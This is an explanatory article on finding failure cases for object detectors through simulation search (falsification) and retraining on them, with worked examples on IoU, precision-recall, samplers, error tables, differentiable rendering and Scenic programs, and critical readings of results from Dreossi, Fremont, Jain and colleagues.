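# Retraining object detectors on failing synthetic scenes found by simulation search

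## From a failing scene to a new training set

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a category, such as "car", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems and robots use detectors to locate vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. Engineers train a detector on images already labelled with the correct boxes, and it tends to do worst on kinds of scene that were rare in those images. The natural remedy is to add more photographs of such scenes, but Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that real images are slow and expensive to collect and label, and that collecting them may be impossible for some events, such as car accidents.

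A search program varies the contents of a simulated scene until the detector fails. The simulator supplies the correct boxes for the failing image, and engineers retrain the detector with such images in its training set. This search is called falsification, a term for any automated search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. A generated scene on which the detector fails by a stated criterion is called a counterexample. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a car detector. An older practice, hard example mining, instead reuses the difficult examples in an existing dataset. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces this practice back to face detectors of the mid-1990s.

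### Scoring a detector

Whether a detector has failed depends on how closely its predicted box must match the true box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

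Many studies accept any box with an IoU above 0.5, so they would count the car as detected. KITTI, a widely used set of labelled driving photographs, is stricter for cars. Its official page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, so the same box counts as a mistake on KITTI.

A correct box is a true positive. A predicted box that matches no object is a false positive, and an object that no box matches is a false negative. When several boxes fit the same object, only the most confident one counts as a true positive and the rest become false positives, a convention that *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021) spells out. Two ratios follow from the counts:

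- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of predicted boxes that are correct;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of objects that the detector found.

Precision and recall can differ sharply on the same image. Fremont and colleagues describe an image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for which their detector returned three cars. Recall was 100%, since the one real car was detected, but precision was 33.3%. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) report the opposite error in *VERIFAI*, where a detector returned one car for an image of two. If that one box was well placed, precision was 100% and recall was 50%.

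Precision and recall also depend on the confidence threshold, the minimum confidence a box needs to count. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a single threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes running the detector over the whole test set, computing precision and recall at a series of thresholds, plotting one against the other, and taking the area under the curve. For example, in a test set with two cars, a detector might predict three boxes: a correct one at confidence 0.9, a wrong one at 0.7 and a correct one at 0.6. At a threshold of 0.8, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. At 0.65, the wrong box also counts, so precision falls to 1/2. At 0.5, all three boxes count, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. If each half of the recall range is assigned the highest precision reached at that recall or above, the two halves get 1 and 2/3, and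 the area is about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over object categories.

"Average precision" scores from different papers are often not comparable, because the term is not always computed the same way. Dreossi and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, use it for the mean of the precision on each image rather than the area under the precision-recall curve. Fremont and colleagues report both and warn readers not to confuse them. KITTI's AP also changed in October 2019, when the benchmark went from 11 sampled points on the recall axis to 40.

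### From scene parameters to a labelled image

A simulator builds each image from scene parameters, the numbers and choices that set the cars' positions and models, the camera angle, the light and the weather. The 2018 generator had 14 parameters, and its designers called their range the modification space. Each input image for their detector, squeezeDet, is 1,248 by 384 pixels and has more than 1.4 million colour values. Searching over 14 parameters is far more manageable than searching over 1.4 million values, and the results are easier to interpret. Changing single pixels can produce patterns that no camera would record, whereas changing a scene parameter moves a car or darkens the sky. The parameters also describe each counterexample, so if many counterexamples share a feature, such as one car partly hiding another, an engineer can name that kind of scene as a failure class.

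The program that generates the image also generates its labels. It placed the car in the scene, so it can work out where the car's box must be. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl, 2025) describes how this works in CARLA, a simulator for driving research. CARLA holds a three-dimensional box around every vehicle. The labelling code rotates and shifts that box into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, and stores the resulting rectangle.

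The exact labels still need filtering, however, because CARLA's standard routine ignores whatever stands between the camera and the car, and so also draws boxes for vehicles behind buildings. Chaar and colleagues call these ghost boxes and remove them with a second simulated camera that colours every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to. They keep a car's box only if at least 10% of its area has the colour for cars. Ghost boxes are a particular problem for a failure search. The search would count an unfiltered ghost box as a car that the detector missed and keep the image as a counterexample, and retraining would then reward the detector for placing cars behind walls. Although the geometry is exact, someone still has to decide how much of a car must be visible before the detector ought to find it. Photographs raise the same problem. In KITTI's hardest images, people failed to recognise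 about 2% of the labelled objects.

Automatic labels make failures easy to collect. KITTI has 14,999 photographs with 80,256 labelled objects. *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation* (2025) lists much larger simulated driving sets, including VIPER, with 254,064 annotated frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and SHIFT, with 2.5 million images from CARLA. Automatic labels save even more work in a failure search, because most scenes are not failures. In one experiment of the 2018 study, 10,000 randomly chosen scenes contained 103 counterexamples. If the scenes had been photographs, someone would have had to draw boxes on all 10,000 to find them, whereas the generator took about 30 seconds of computing to produce a counterexample to the first detector. Researchers have since run similar searches with generative image models instead of simulators. In *AUTHENTICATION*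 (2025), 6.58% of the driving images from such a model made a detector fail.

### One turn of the loop

In the simplest case, a sampler picks parameters for a scene with one car, such as a white car a short distance ahead on a forest road at noon, turned slightly away from the camera. The simulator renders the image and stores the car's true bounding box as the label. The detector returns three boxes. A checking program compares them with the label and finds that only one fits, so precision is 33% and recall is 100%. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues counted an image as a failure if either figure fell below 75%, so this scene is a counterexample by their rule. The program stores the image, label and parameters, and the sampler moves on to another scene.

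Once engineers have collected enough failing images, they add them to the training set and retrain the detector. The simulator's label for the white car is still a single box, so training now penalises the detector's two extra boxes. Engineers can then run the search again on the retrained detector.

The 2018 study counted a scene as a failure when precision or recall fell below 0.75. Its scenes held one, two or three cars, so a single missed car always made the scene a failure. A single surplus box did too, unless the detector had found all three cars in a three-car scene, which made precision exactly 0.75. A different cut-off would have put a different mix of errors in the training set.

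The other choice is the sampler. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, who built VERIFAI, a software toolkit for such searches, distinguish passive samplers, which ignore earlier results, from active ones, which use them to decide where to look next. Active samplers find failures efficiently, but those failures tend to be less varied than the ones passive samplers find. In one VERIFAI experiment, an active search changed the positions and colours of objects around a simulated self-driving car that used a neural network to judge its distance from traffic cones. The search found a failure that few engineers would have thought to write a test for by hand. When an orange car stood behind the cones, the network did not detect them, so the self-driving car began its lane change too late and crashed.

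### Adding, replacing and testing

Targeted augmentation means putting images into the training set because the detector fails on them or on their failure class. Some studies add the new images to the old ones. In their main comparison, Dreossi and colleagues added 750 counterexamples to a training set of 1,500. This made the set 50% larger, so any improvement may come partly from having more data, or from the extra training steps if the number of passes over the data stays the same.

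Other studies replace images and hold the size of the set constant. Fremont and colleagues swapped 250 images in a set of 5,000, and in a separate experiment 400 in a set of 4,000. The size of the set then can't explain a difference in results, though the choice of images to remove may affect them. For the set of 5,000, they therefore averaged over eight training runs, each with a different random selection. Replacement is the fairer test of whether targeting helps, although adding images is closer to what an engineer with a simulator and spare computing time would do. With either method, showing that the *failing* images mattered requires training another detector with the same number of ordinary new scenes.

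A claim that retraining "worked" also depends on the test images. The original test set, held out from the same source as the first training set, shows whether the detector still handles ordinary scenes. In much of the founding work, this test set is also synthetic. For example, the 750 test images in the 2018 study came from the same generator as the training images.

The failure test set consists of held-out counterexamples or fresh images from the failure class. The search selected the held-out counterexamples because the first detector fails on them, so that detector is bound to score low, and almost any other detector might do better because its weaknesses are somewhat different. Fresh images from the class do not have this bias. Fremont and colleagues tested on 200 such images, all showing one car partly covering another.

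A detector that does well on synthetic test sets may not do well on a real benchmark, which is a labelled test set of camera photographs, such as KITTI. According to *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026), detectors trained only on synthetic images often do worse in the real world because rendered images still differ from real ones. The training recipe also matters. *RealDriveSim* (2025) tests detectors on real validation sets and separates the results for those trained only on synthetic images from the results for those then trained further on real ones. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues deliberately used only images from their generator, so that all training and test images would come from one source, and left photographs to future work.

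### The positions and what divides them

The most direct proposal is to add the failures that the search finds to the training set. The reasoning is that a counterexample contains something the detector has not yet learned, while a random new image may well not. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation*, a 2026 paper on simulation for robots, similarly argues that augmentation should start from a model's known weaknesses rather than be generic and random. Another approach, used with Scenic, a programming language for describing families of scenes, is to generalize a single failure into a broader scenario and sample from that, since a detector that trains on near-copies of one image may learn only that image. Others would keep the search running throughout training, arguing that a detector's weak points shift as it learns.

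Another group would first make the images realistic through image translation, in which a generative network turns a simulator's output into something like a photograph with the same layout and labels. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), adding simulator scenes converted this way to real images from other areas raised one three-dimensional detector's mAP on a target region from 39.98 to 51.02. Sceptics doubt that targeting is what helps, and suspect that ordinary extra data or longer training would work as well.

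The disagreement is partly over that comparison with ordinary data, and partly over whether retraining repairs the whole failure class or only scenes close to the ones added, and whether accuracy on real photographs survives. The hardest question to settle is what the detector has learned. Every failing image from one simulator shares that simulator's rendering artifacts, such as regularities of texture, edges, light or noise, and a detector could come to rely on those instead of the scene. Matching outputs on real and synthetic images cannot rule this out. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real driving scenes with synthetic twins and found that agreement between a network's outputs was at most weakly related to whether it had used the same parts of the image. Their three networks did steering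 and segmentation (labelling an image pixel by pixel), so the result is only a warning for detectors.

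## Adding the failures that the search finds

In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues argued for adding the failing images themselves to the training set. They criticised ordinary data augmentation, in which engineers crop, flip or recolour training images without checking what the detector has learned. The altered image may show a scene that the detector already handles well, whereas a counterexample is an image that the detector got wrong and can still learn from.

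Their detector failed on only about 1% of random scenes, so 750 new random scenes would include about eight failures, whereas 750 scenes chosen by a search can all be failures. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) raises the same concern about generative image models, whose plausible images may not add useful training information. It compares several ways of planning new images, including one that uses feedback from the detector.

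Dreossi and colleagues took the idea from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In counterexample-guided synthesis, one procedure generates a program, a checker searches for an input on which it fails, and the first procedure uses that input to generate a better program. In their version, the detector is the program. The analogy is imperfect because a synthesised program normally has to handle every counterexample found so far, whereas a detector can keep failing on images in its own training set.

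### Cars pasted onto roads

The 2018 generator is much cruder than a driving simulator such as CARLA. It pastes one to three cars, chosen from 36 models seen from the front or the rear, onto one of 35 road backgrounds, such as a desert, a forest or a freeway. It then adjusts the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the whole picture.

A user draws a trapezoid on each background to mark where cars may stand, which keeps them on the road. The user also sets a car's size at the near and far edges, and the generator interpolates between them to keep the sizes believable. If a car at the far edge is a fifth as large as one at the near edge, a car halfway between is 0.6 times the near-edge size. The generator also checks that every pasted car is visible.

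The 14 scene parameters are the background, three car models, a sideways position and a depth for each of three cars, and the four picture settings. Without counting positions or picture settings, the library allows about 1.6 million combinations of a background and three car models (35 × 36 × 36 × 36). A training set of 1,500 random images can contain less than 0.1% of them.

Dreossi and colleagues also define a distance between two scenes, so that a search can avoid collecting near-copies:

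distance = (number of differences in background and car models) + √(sum of squared differences in the other ten parameters)

In the paper's example, two images have the same background and cars, but one car moves from position (0.50, 0.41) to (0.20, 0.80). The first term is 0 and the second is √(0.30² + 0.39²), or about 0.49. The paper gives 0.48, presumably from unrounded positions. If the background and one car model change instead, the distance is 2.

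### Four samplers

The study compares four ways of choosing the next scene. Uniform sampling draws every parameter at random from its range. It is simple, but by chance it produces clusters of similar scenes in some places and leaves gaps in others.

A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly. Each parameter has a different prime number as its base, and its value in the nth scene is n written in that base, with the digits reversed and placed after the point. The first four values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 in base 2, and 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9 in base 3. With two parameters, the first two scenes therefore lie at (1/2, 1/3) and (1/4, 2/3), and later scenes fall in the gaps. With many parameters, it takes more scenes to fill the space evenly. A plain Halton sequence with 14 parameters uses the prime 43 for the last one, whose first 42 values climb in equal steps from 1/43 to 42/43.

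The third sampler draws at random but accepts a counterexample only if its distance from the others is at least 0.5. Any change of background or car model adds at least 1 to the distance, so the constraint can only reject a scene that has the same background and car models as an earlier one.

Cross-entropy sampling is the only active method of the four. It draws scenes from a probability distribution, looks at which of them the detector handled worst, and shifts the distribution towards those. Suppose a sampler chooses among four kinds of background and starts with a probability of 0.25 for each. It generates 20 scenes and keeps the five with the worst scores. Three of these show a forest, one a tunnel, one a city and none a desert, so their shares are q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). The sampler then looks for the probabilities p that minimise the cross-entropy:

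H(q, p) = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

With the old probabilities, H is 1.39. Setting p equal to q reduces H to its minimum of 0.95, but the next batch would then show a forest 60% of the time and never a desert. Many implementations move p only part of the way toward q, so that one unlucky batch doesn't eliminate an option. If the new shares get a weight of 0.7 and the old probabilities a weight of 0.3, the probability of a forest rises to 0.495 and that of a desert falls to 0.075. After several updates, most scenes come from the regions where the detector does worst.

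### The comparison with ordinary augmentation

Dreossi and colleagues trained squeezeDet on 1,500 random images from their generator. On 750 more random images, the detector reached a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 98.4%. They then used each of the four samplers to collect 1,500 counterexamples to this detector. For each sampler, they added half of the counterexamples to the original training set and used the other half as a failure test set. A fifth test set mixed counterexamples from all four samplers.

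For ordinary augmentation, the study altered half of the original training images by cropping 10 to 20% from each side, flipping horizontally with a probability of 60%, and blurring. Every detector trained for 65 epochs, or passes over its training set, and the results are averages over five experiments. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

| Training set | Uniform failures | Halton failures | Cross-entropy failures | Minimum-distance failures | Mixed failures |
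|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 images | 61.7 / 74.3 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 37.2 / 48.7 | 74.3 / 83.7 | 64.1 / 76.3 |
| With cropping, flipping and blurring | 69.1 / 80.8 | 68.2 / 79.9 | 39.2 / 51.2 | 78.2 / 87.7 | 69.9 / 81.4 |
| Plus 750 uniform failures | 76.3 / 86.7 | 75.2 / 86.7 | 58.9 / 72.4 | 84.8 / 97.5 | 77.0 / 88.2 |
| Plus 750 Halton failures | 79.2 / 86.7 | 78.4 / 87.3 | 56.4 / 66.9 | 86.5 / 96.0 | 79.8 / 88.3 |
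| Plus 750 cross-entropy failures | 77.8 / 78.0 | 76.3 / 77.2 | 61.4 / 70.1 | 86.7 / 85.4 | 78.4 / 78.7 |
| Plus 750 minimum-distance failures | 75.2 / 86.4 | 75.6 / 87.2 | 60.6 / 72.0 | 86.8 / 96.1 | 76.7 / 88.2 |

Averaged over the five test sets, adding counterexamples raised precision by 14.4 to 16.1 points, depending on the sampler. Ordinary augmentation (cropping, flipping and blurring) raised it by 4.9 points. The gap is widest on the cross-entropy failures, where ordinary augmentation added 2 points and the counterexamples added 19 to 24.

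The study tested no detector on real images, so its results do not show that any of these detectors would find more cars in photographs.

Comparing with the first row of the table also exaggerates the gains, because the search chose test images that the first detector got wrong. The second row is a fairer comparison, since the search did not choose images based on the mistakes of the detector trained with cropping and flipping. However, that detector had seen no new scenes, and the study did not train one on 750 ordinary new scenes from the generator.

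Within these limits, the table gives one good reason to think that the detectors learned something general about the generator's scenes, rather than only patterns specific to one sampler. Every sampler's counterexamples helped on every test set, and the detector trained on Halton failures had higher precision on the uniform failures than the detector trained on uniform failures did. But none of the retrained detectors came close to its original standard. On the cross-entropy failures, the best precision was 61.4% and the best recall was 72.4%.

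Dreossi and colleagues conclude that Halton sampling tends to give the best overall results and credit the diversity of its scenes. Their table barely supports this, because the differences between samplers are too small to need an explanation. They report an average recall gain of 14.57 points for Halton, but the figures in the table average 13.3. With the corrected figure, the mean of the precision and recall gains is 14.7 points for Halton, 14.6 for the minimum-distance sampler and 14.5 for uniform sampling.

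Cross-entropy sampling produced the largest gain in precision, 16.1 points, but raised recall by only 6.2 points, less than half the gain from any other sampler. The detector may have mainly learned to drop surplus boxes, which raises precision without finding more cars. This is a guess, because the study does not break down the errors, but it would fit the tendency of active samplers to collect many examples of the same mistake.

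Finding a counterexample to the first detector took an average of 30 seconds with uniform sampling, 55 with the minimum distance and 92 with Halton. At those rates, finding 1,500 would take about 12.5, 23 and 38 hours. The paper gives no time for cross-entropy sampling. These figures give little reason to prefer another method to uniform sampling, which was the fastest of the three and almost as good.

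### Error tables

Dreossi and colleagues store each counterexample as a row in an error table, with its features in the columns, because an engineer cannot tell from a folder of failing images why the detector failed. One row in their example table is for a Toyota in a tunnel, with a brightness of 0.9, a sideways position of 0.2 and a depth of 0.9.

Some columns hold values that the sampler sets directly, such as brightness or the background image's number. Others hold descriptions that a person has attached to the library, such as the colour of a car or the word "forest". The analysis also depends on whether a feature has a natural order, as brightness does. For features without one, such as car models and backgrounds, the program counts which combinations occur most often. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so the user has to limit their size.

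In a set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing it. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that "The model does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". That claim is too strong for 13 cases out of 500. The set contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the detector handled the same combination correctly. If the library has many white cars and forest roads, the combination will appear often among both failures and successes.

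Counts of how often each car model and background appears among the failures are easier to trust when the scenes are sampled uniformly, because each car model is then as likely to appear as any other, and so is each background. In a further analysis of failures found this way, the most frequent cars were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, all with unusual designs. The most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the dense detail in these backgrounds leads the detector to report cars that are not there.

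The table can also steer the search. If a background or a car model recurs among the failures, the sampler can concentrate on it and vary the rest. If the recurring feature is a description, such as "forest", the program first has to look up which library images it applies to. Dreossi and colleagues narrowed their sampler in this way and ran each method for 10,000 tries:

| Sampler | Failures in 10,000 tries |
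|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 96 |
| Uniform | 103 |
| Halton | 287 |
| Guided by the error table | 329 |

The guided sampler found about three times as many failures as uniform sampling. Its lead over Halton sampling is much smaller, and Halton sampling doesn't require analysing earlier failures. The Halton figure is also hard to reconcile with the search times, which were 92 seconds for Halton and 30 seconds for uniform sampling. If Halton finds a failure every 35 tries and uniform sampling every 97, each Halton try took more than eight times as long. Computing the next Halton point is trivial, so the sampler itself should not cause such a delay. The two experiments may have differed in some way that the paper does not mention.

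Retraining squeezeDet with only 250 images from the guided search, a third of the usual number, gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed failures. Retraining with 750 uniform failures gave almost the same results, and the two versions were also close on the uniform, Halton and minimum-distance failures. The paper reports no result for the detector retrained with 250 images on the cross-entropy failures, which were the hardest.

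Perhaps any 250 counterexamples would have been enough, even without the error table. The study's experiment with repeated rounds of retraining supports this possibility. In its first round, about 255 uniformly sampled counterexamples gave slightly better precision and recall than 750 did on the same failure test set.

### Two readings of the principal components

For features with a natural order, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. This direction, called the first principal component, is a list of numbers, one for each feature. A large number means that the points vary widely along that feature.

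According to the paper, the detector is sensitive to features with small values, while a feature with a large value is a "don't care" because the detector fails whatever the feature's setting. This rule makes sense for a table that contains only failures. Suppose three failing scenes have a car at sideways positions 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all three have a brightness close to 0.3. The first component points almost entirely along position. The detector failed with the car on the left, in the middle and on the right, so position made little difference. The failures all occurred at about the same brightness, which suggests that darkness was the problem.

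The paper draws opposite conclusions about the first car's sideways position from two similar sets of values. In the analysis of 500 counterexamples, the largest values were 0.74 for sideways position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast. By the stated rule, these features matter least, yet the paper concludes that the detector is not robust to changes in them and recommends that the sampler vary the sideways position first. In the later analysis behind the guided search, the values were 0.77 for sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. There the paper concludes that the detector is more sensitive to changes in the picture than to where the cars stand, which agrees with the rule.

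The second reading is better but still too strong. A principal component has a length of 1, so the squares of its values add up to 1. The four reported values account for 0.97 of that total, so none of the other six can exceed about 0.16. Five of those six are also car positions. By the paper's rule, the detector should be most sensitive to these positions, which contradicts the conclusion that position matters less than the look of the picture.

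The rule needs a safeguard that the paper does not describe. A feature can have a large value just because the sampler varied it over a wide range. Checking only the first component can also miss a feature whose value is small there but large in the second. Comparing the spread of the failures with the spread of all the scenes the sampler tried would deal with the first problem, and the program already has those scenes.

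The confusion does not change the fact that the narrowed search found 329 failures. But it is unclear which part of the analysis helped, because the paper does not separate the effect of the principal components from that of the frequent cars and backgrounds.

### The method as a toolkit

VERIFAI, the toolkit for failure searches, packages this method for reuse. In the VERIFAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues explain that an engineer can study the error table after the search, or the program can use it during the search to decide where to sample next. Besides the 2018 samplers, the toolkit offers Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how well the system will do in untried scenes and uses the estimate to choose the next one.

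VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* includes a runnable version of the 2018 experiment, now with 37 backgrounds. After the search, the program can get images for retraining by drawing rows at random from the error table, by taking the *k* rows that are most alike, or by generating new scenes from the principal components. Random rows cover many kinds of failure instead of concentrating the new training data on one, as the most similar rows do. The example makes only 20 tries by default and sets *k* to 4, so it demonstrates the procedure but doesn't produce a useful training set.

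The example also records only whether the detector passed or failed each image. The toolkit's driving examples use a graded score, which is positive when the system meets its requirement and negative when it doesn't. An active sampler can learn more from a graded score because near misses help guide its search. With only pass or fail, it has no such guidance until it finds its first failure. The VERIFAI paper reports no new retraining results and refers readers to the 2018 study.

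### Searching with gradients

All of these samplers treat the generator and the detector as a closed box: they try a scene and look at the result. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, replace the trial and error with calculus. A differentiable renderer is an image generator for which a program can compute how every pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly. Neural networks already allow the same calculation from pixels to error. Chaining the two gives the effect of each scene parameter on the network's error:

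gradient of the error in θ = (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ × gradient of the error in the image

Here θ stands for the scene parameters and R for the renderer. The simplest version of the search moves every parameter by a fixed step in the direction that increases the detector's error. If the detector does worse when a car turns clockwise and better when it moves left, the program turns the car clockwise and moves it right. It then renders the new scene and repeats the calculation. Jain and colleagues adapted three such methods from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes that fool a network.

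Most of their evidence concerns image classification, in which a network names the single object in an image and draws no boxes. They rendered objects from 12 categories, tested a classifier called VGG-16, and retrained it with half of its training images replaced by counterexamples. For detection, they used squeezeDet on re-rendered scenes from VKITTI, a synthetic driving dataset modelled on KITTI, and replaced a quarter of the training images. The ranges in the table cover the three search methods.

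| Network and task | Synthetic test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, classification | Ordinary | 98.6% accuracy | 97.8–98.0% |
| VGG-16, classification | Counterexamples to the first network | 48.5–65.7% | 90.7–95.9% |
| VGG-16, classification | New counterexamples from a search against each network | 48.3–68.5% | 79.7–91.8% |
| squeezeDet, detection | Ordinary | 99.4 mAP | 84.7 mAP |
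| squeezeDet, detection | Counterexamples | 65.9 mAP | 72.8 mAP |

The results for VGG-16 are strong. The retrained classifier resisted even a fresh search against itself and lost less than one point on ordinary images. The results for a second classifier, ResNet-50, are less convincing. Its retrained versions did better than the original against fresh searches in five comparisons and worse in four, although according to the table's caption, robustness improved against every method. Even this mixed result is uncertain, because the scores listed for the original ResNet-50 are identical to those for VGG-16, which suggests a copying error.

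The detector gained 7 points on counterexamples but lost nearly 15 on ordinary scenes, where its recall also fell from 100% to 93.7%. This would usually be a bad trade, since a car's camera mostly records ordinary scenes.

The labels are one possible cause. Jain and colleagues moved, turned and reshaped the cars only slightly so that they could reuse the original boxes. Those boxes may still have fitted slightly badly, giving the detector poor examples to learn from. If so, part of the drop to 65.9 mAP also came from the labels rather than the detector. The rendering was poor as well. Thirty online participants rated the altered driving scenes 4.74 out of 10 for realism on average, against 6.35 for the single objects.

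Jain and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on their claim that gradients find useful images with fewer tries than sampling. For each image, the sampling baselines tried five random or Halton rotations and kept the most damaging one. The gradient searches also took five steps per image, and each step requires a rendering and a pass through the network. For VGG-16, the simplest gradient method could turn an object by up to 0.75 radians in those five steps, the same limit as the wider sampling range. Halton sampling over that range cut accuracy to 27.4%, while the best gradient method cut it only to 48.5%. They report no network retrained on the sampled images, so there is no evidence on which kind of search gives better training data.

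A gradient search may also find weaknesses that are more specific to one network than to a kind of scene. When Jain and colleagues tested another detector, YOLOv3, on the driving counterexamples, its mAP was 87.5, compared with 91.3 on ordinary test images. SqueezeDet's mAP had dropped by more than 33 points on the same counterexamples. If a second detector handles most of these scenes, an engineer will have trouble naming the failure class they belong to.

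*Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) applies the same principle to a generator that is itself a neural network. The generator learns to paint defects such as cracks into road images while a detector learns to find them. The program places each defect, so the labels are again automatic. The detector trains to reduce its error on these images, and the generator's training includes a term that rewards increasing that error. The gradient changes the generator's weights, so there is no list of positions, models and light settings to build an error table from.

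## Sampling a broader scenario built from the failure

To keep a detector from learning only one failing image, Fremont and colleagues have an engineer work out which features of the scene cause the error, write a short program that describes all scenes with those features, and draw new training images from the program. Such scenes are then more common in the training set than on ordinary roads.

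The main decision is how broad to make the program. It can place a car at exact coordinates and reproduce a single image, or add a little random noise and produce near-copies. It can also allow any car on any road, which covers almost everything. In a longer version of the Scenic paper, Fremont and colleagues suggest that the most useful programs lie between these extremes, such as one that describes "a badly-parked car".

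Images from a broader program may include many that the detector already handles, whereas a set of counterexamples contains only failures. But the broader program's images vary in everything that the engineer did not hold constant.

### A Scenic program

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. Where an ordinary program needs a number, a Scenic program can give a range or a list of options, and every run draws new values. After a line that loads the roads and cars of the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), the program for overlapping cars has five statements:

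| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `wiggle = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)` | Draws an angle of up to 10° to either side |
| `ego = Car with roadDeviation wiggle` | Places the car that carries the camera, turned from the road's direction by that angle |
| `c = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` | Places a second car in view and draws a new angle for it |
| `leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)` | Picks left or right, and a shift of 1.25 to 2.75 metres |
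| `Car beyond c by (leftRight, Range(4, 10)), with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` | Places a third car 4 to 10 metres behind the second, as seen from the camera, with the sideways shift |

Scenic fills in whatever the program leaves out. By default, it places a car at a random point on a road, picks one of 13 models, and draws the colour according to real-world statistics. It also varies the time of day and the weather.

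Overlap between the cars comes from perspective, and no statement specifies it. Suppose the nearer car is 1.8 metres wide and directly ahead, with its rear 10 metres from the camera. The farther car is equally wide and 6 metres further back and 2 metres to the right. An object's sideways position in the image is proportional to its sideways distance divided by its depth. The nearer car's right edge is therefore at 0.9/10 = 0.09, and the farther car's left edge is at (2 − 0.9)/16 ≈ 0.07. The nearer car hides the strip between these two positions, which is just under a fifth of the farther car's width.

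Scenic also discards any scene in which two cars overlap, a car leaves the permitted area, or a car is out of the camera's view. Users can add their own requirements. The sampler keeps drawing scenes until one meets every requirement, which took Fremont and colleagues a few seconds and at most several hundred tries for any reasonable program. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, applies the same idea to moving traffic by giving ranges for the test car's target speed and braking force, so that one program describes many situations.

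Early versions of Scenic, like CARLA's standard labelling routine, ignored anything standing between the camera and an object, which matters for training data. As Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) explain in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, Scenic checked only whether the corners of the object's box lay within the camera's field of view, and users had to remove the affected images by hand. Version 3.0 traces rays from the camera to the object instead. Fremont and colleagues also filtered their images by hand for a separate reason. They had reconstructed the game's road map from a picture of it, and errors in the reconstruction put some cars on pavements.

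### The arithmetic of over-representation

Let *p* be the share of the training set that already belongs to the failure class, and *a* the fraction of the set that an engineer replaces, choosing the images to remove at random. A fraction 1 − *a* of the old images remains, and about *p* of these belong to the class. All the new images belong to it, so its share becomes:

new share = (1 − a)p + a

If a difficult class makes up 1% of a training set of 5,000 images, replacing 5% of the set with images from that class raises its share to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595, or 5.95%. The number of images from the class rises about sixfold, from 50 to about 298, while the number of other images falls by only 5%, from 4,950 to about 4,702.

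The trade is much less favourable when the class is already common. If the class makes up 20% of the training set, replacing 5% of the set with images of that class raises its share only to 24%. Fremont and colleagues say that the original training set in their overlap experiment already contained many images of overlapping cars. They do not give the share, but the increase was probably well below sixfold.

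### Training on overlapping cars

The original training images came from Driving in the Matrix, a dataset of screenshots taken while GTA V's own software drove around at random. Fremont and colleagues trained squeezeDet on 5,000 of these images, then replaced 250 of them with images from the overlapping-cars program and trained again. The results below are percentages averaged over eight training runs.

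| Test set and measure | Original 5,000 images | With 250 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary images, recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Ordinary images, AP | 36.1 ± 1.1 | 36.0 ± 1.0 |
| Overlapping cars, precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlapping cars, recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Overlapping cars, AP | 61.7 ± 2.2 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |

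The paper does not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations across the eight runs, the standard error of the 6.1-point gain in precision is √((6.1² + 3.2²)/8), or about 2.4 points. The gain is 2.5 times as large, so it is probably real. Recall rose by 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.6, so that gain could easily be noise. The strongest evidence of improvement is the 4.1-point rise in AP, which has a standard error of 0.9. Because AP covers a range of confidence thresholds, its rise also makes it unlikely that the retrained detector merely became more cautious about reporting cars.

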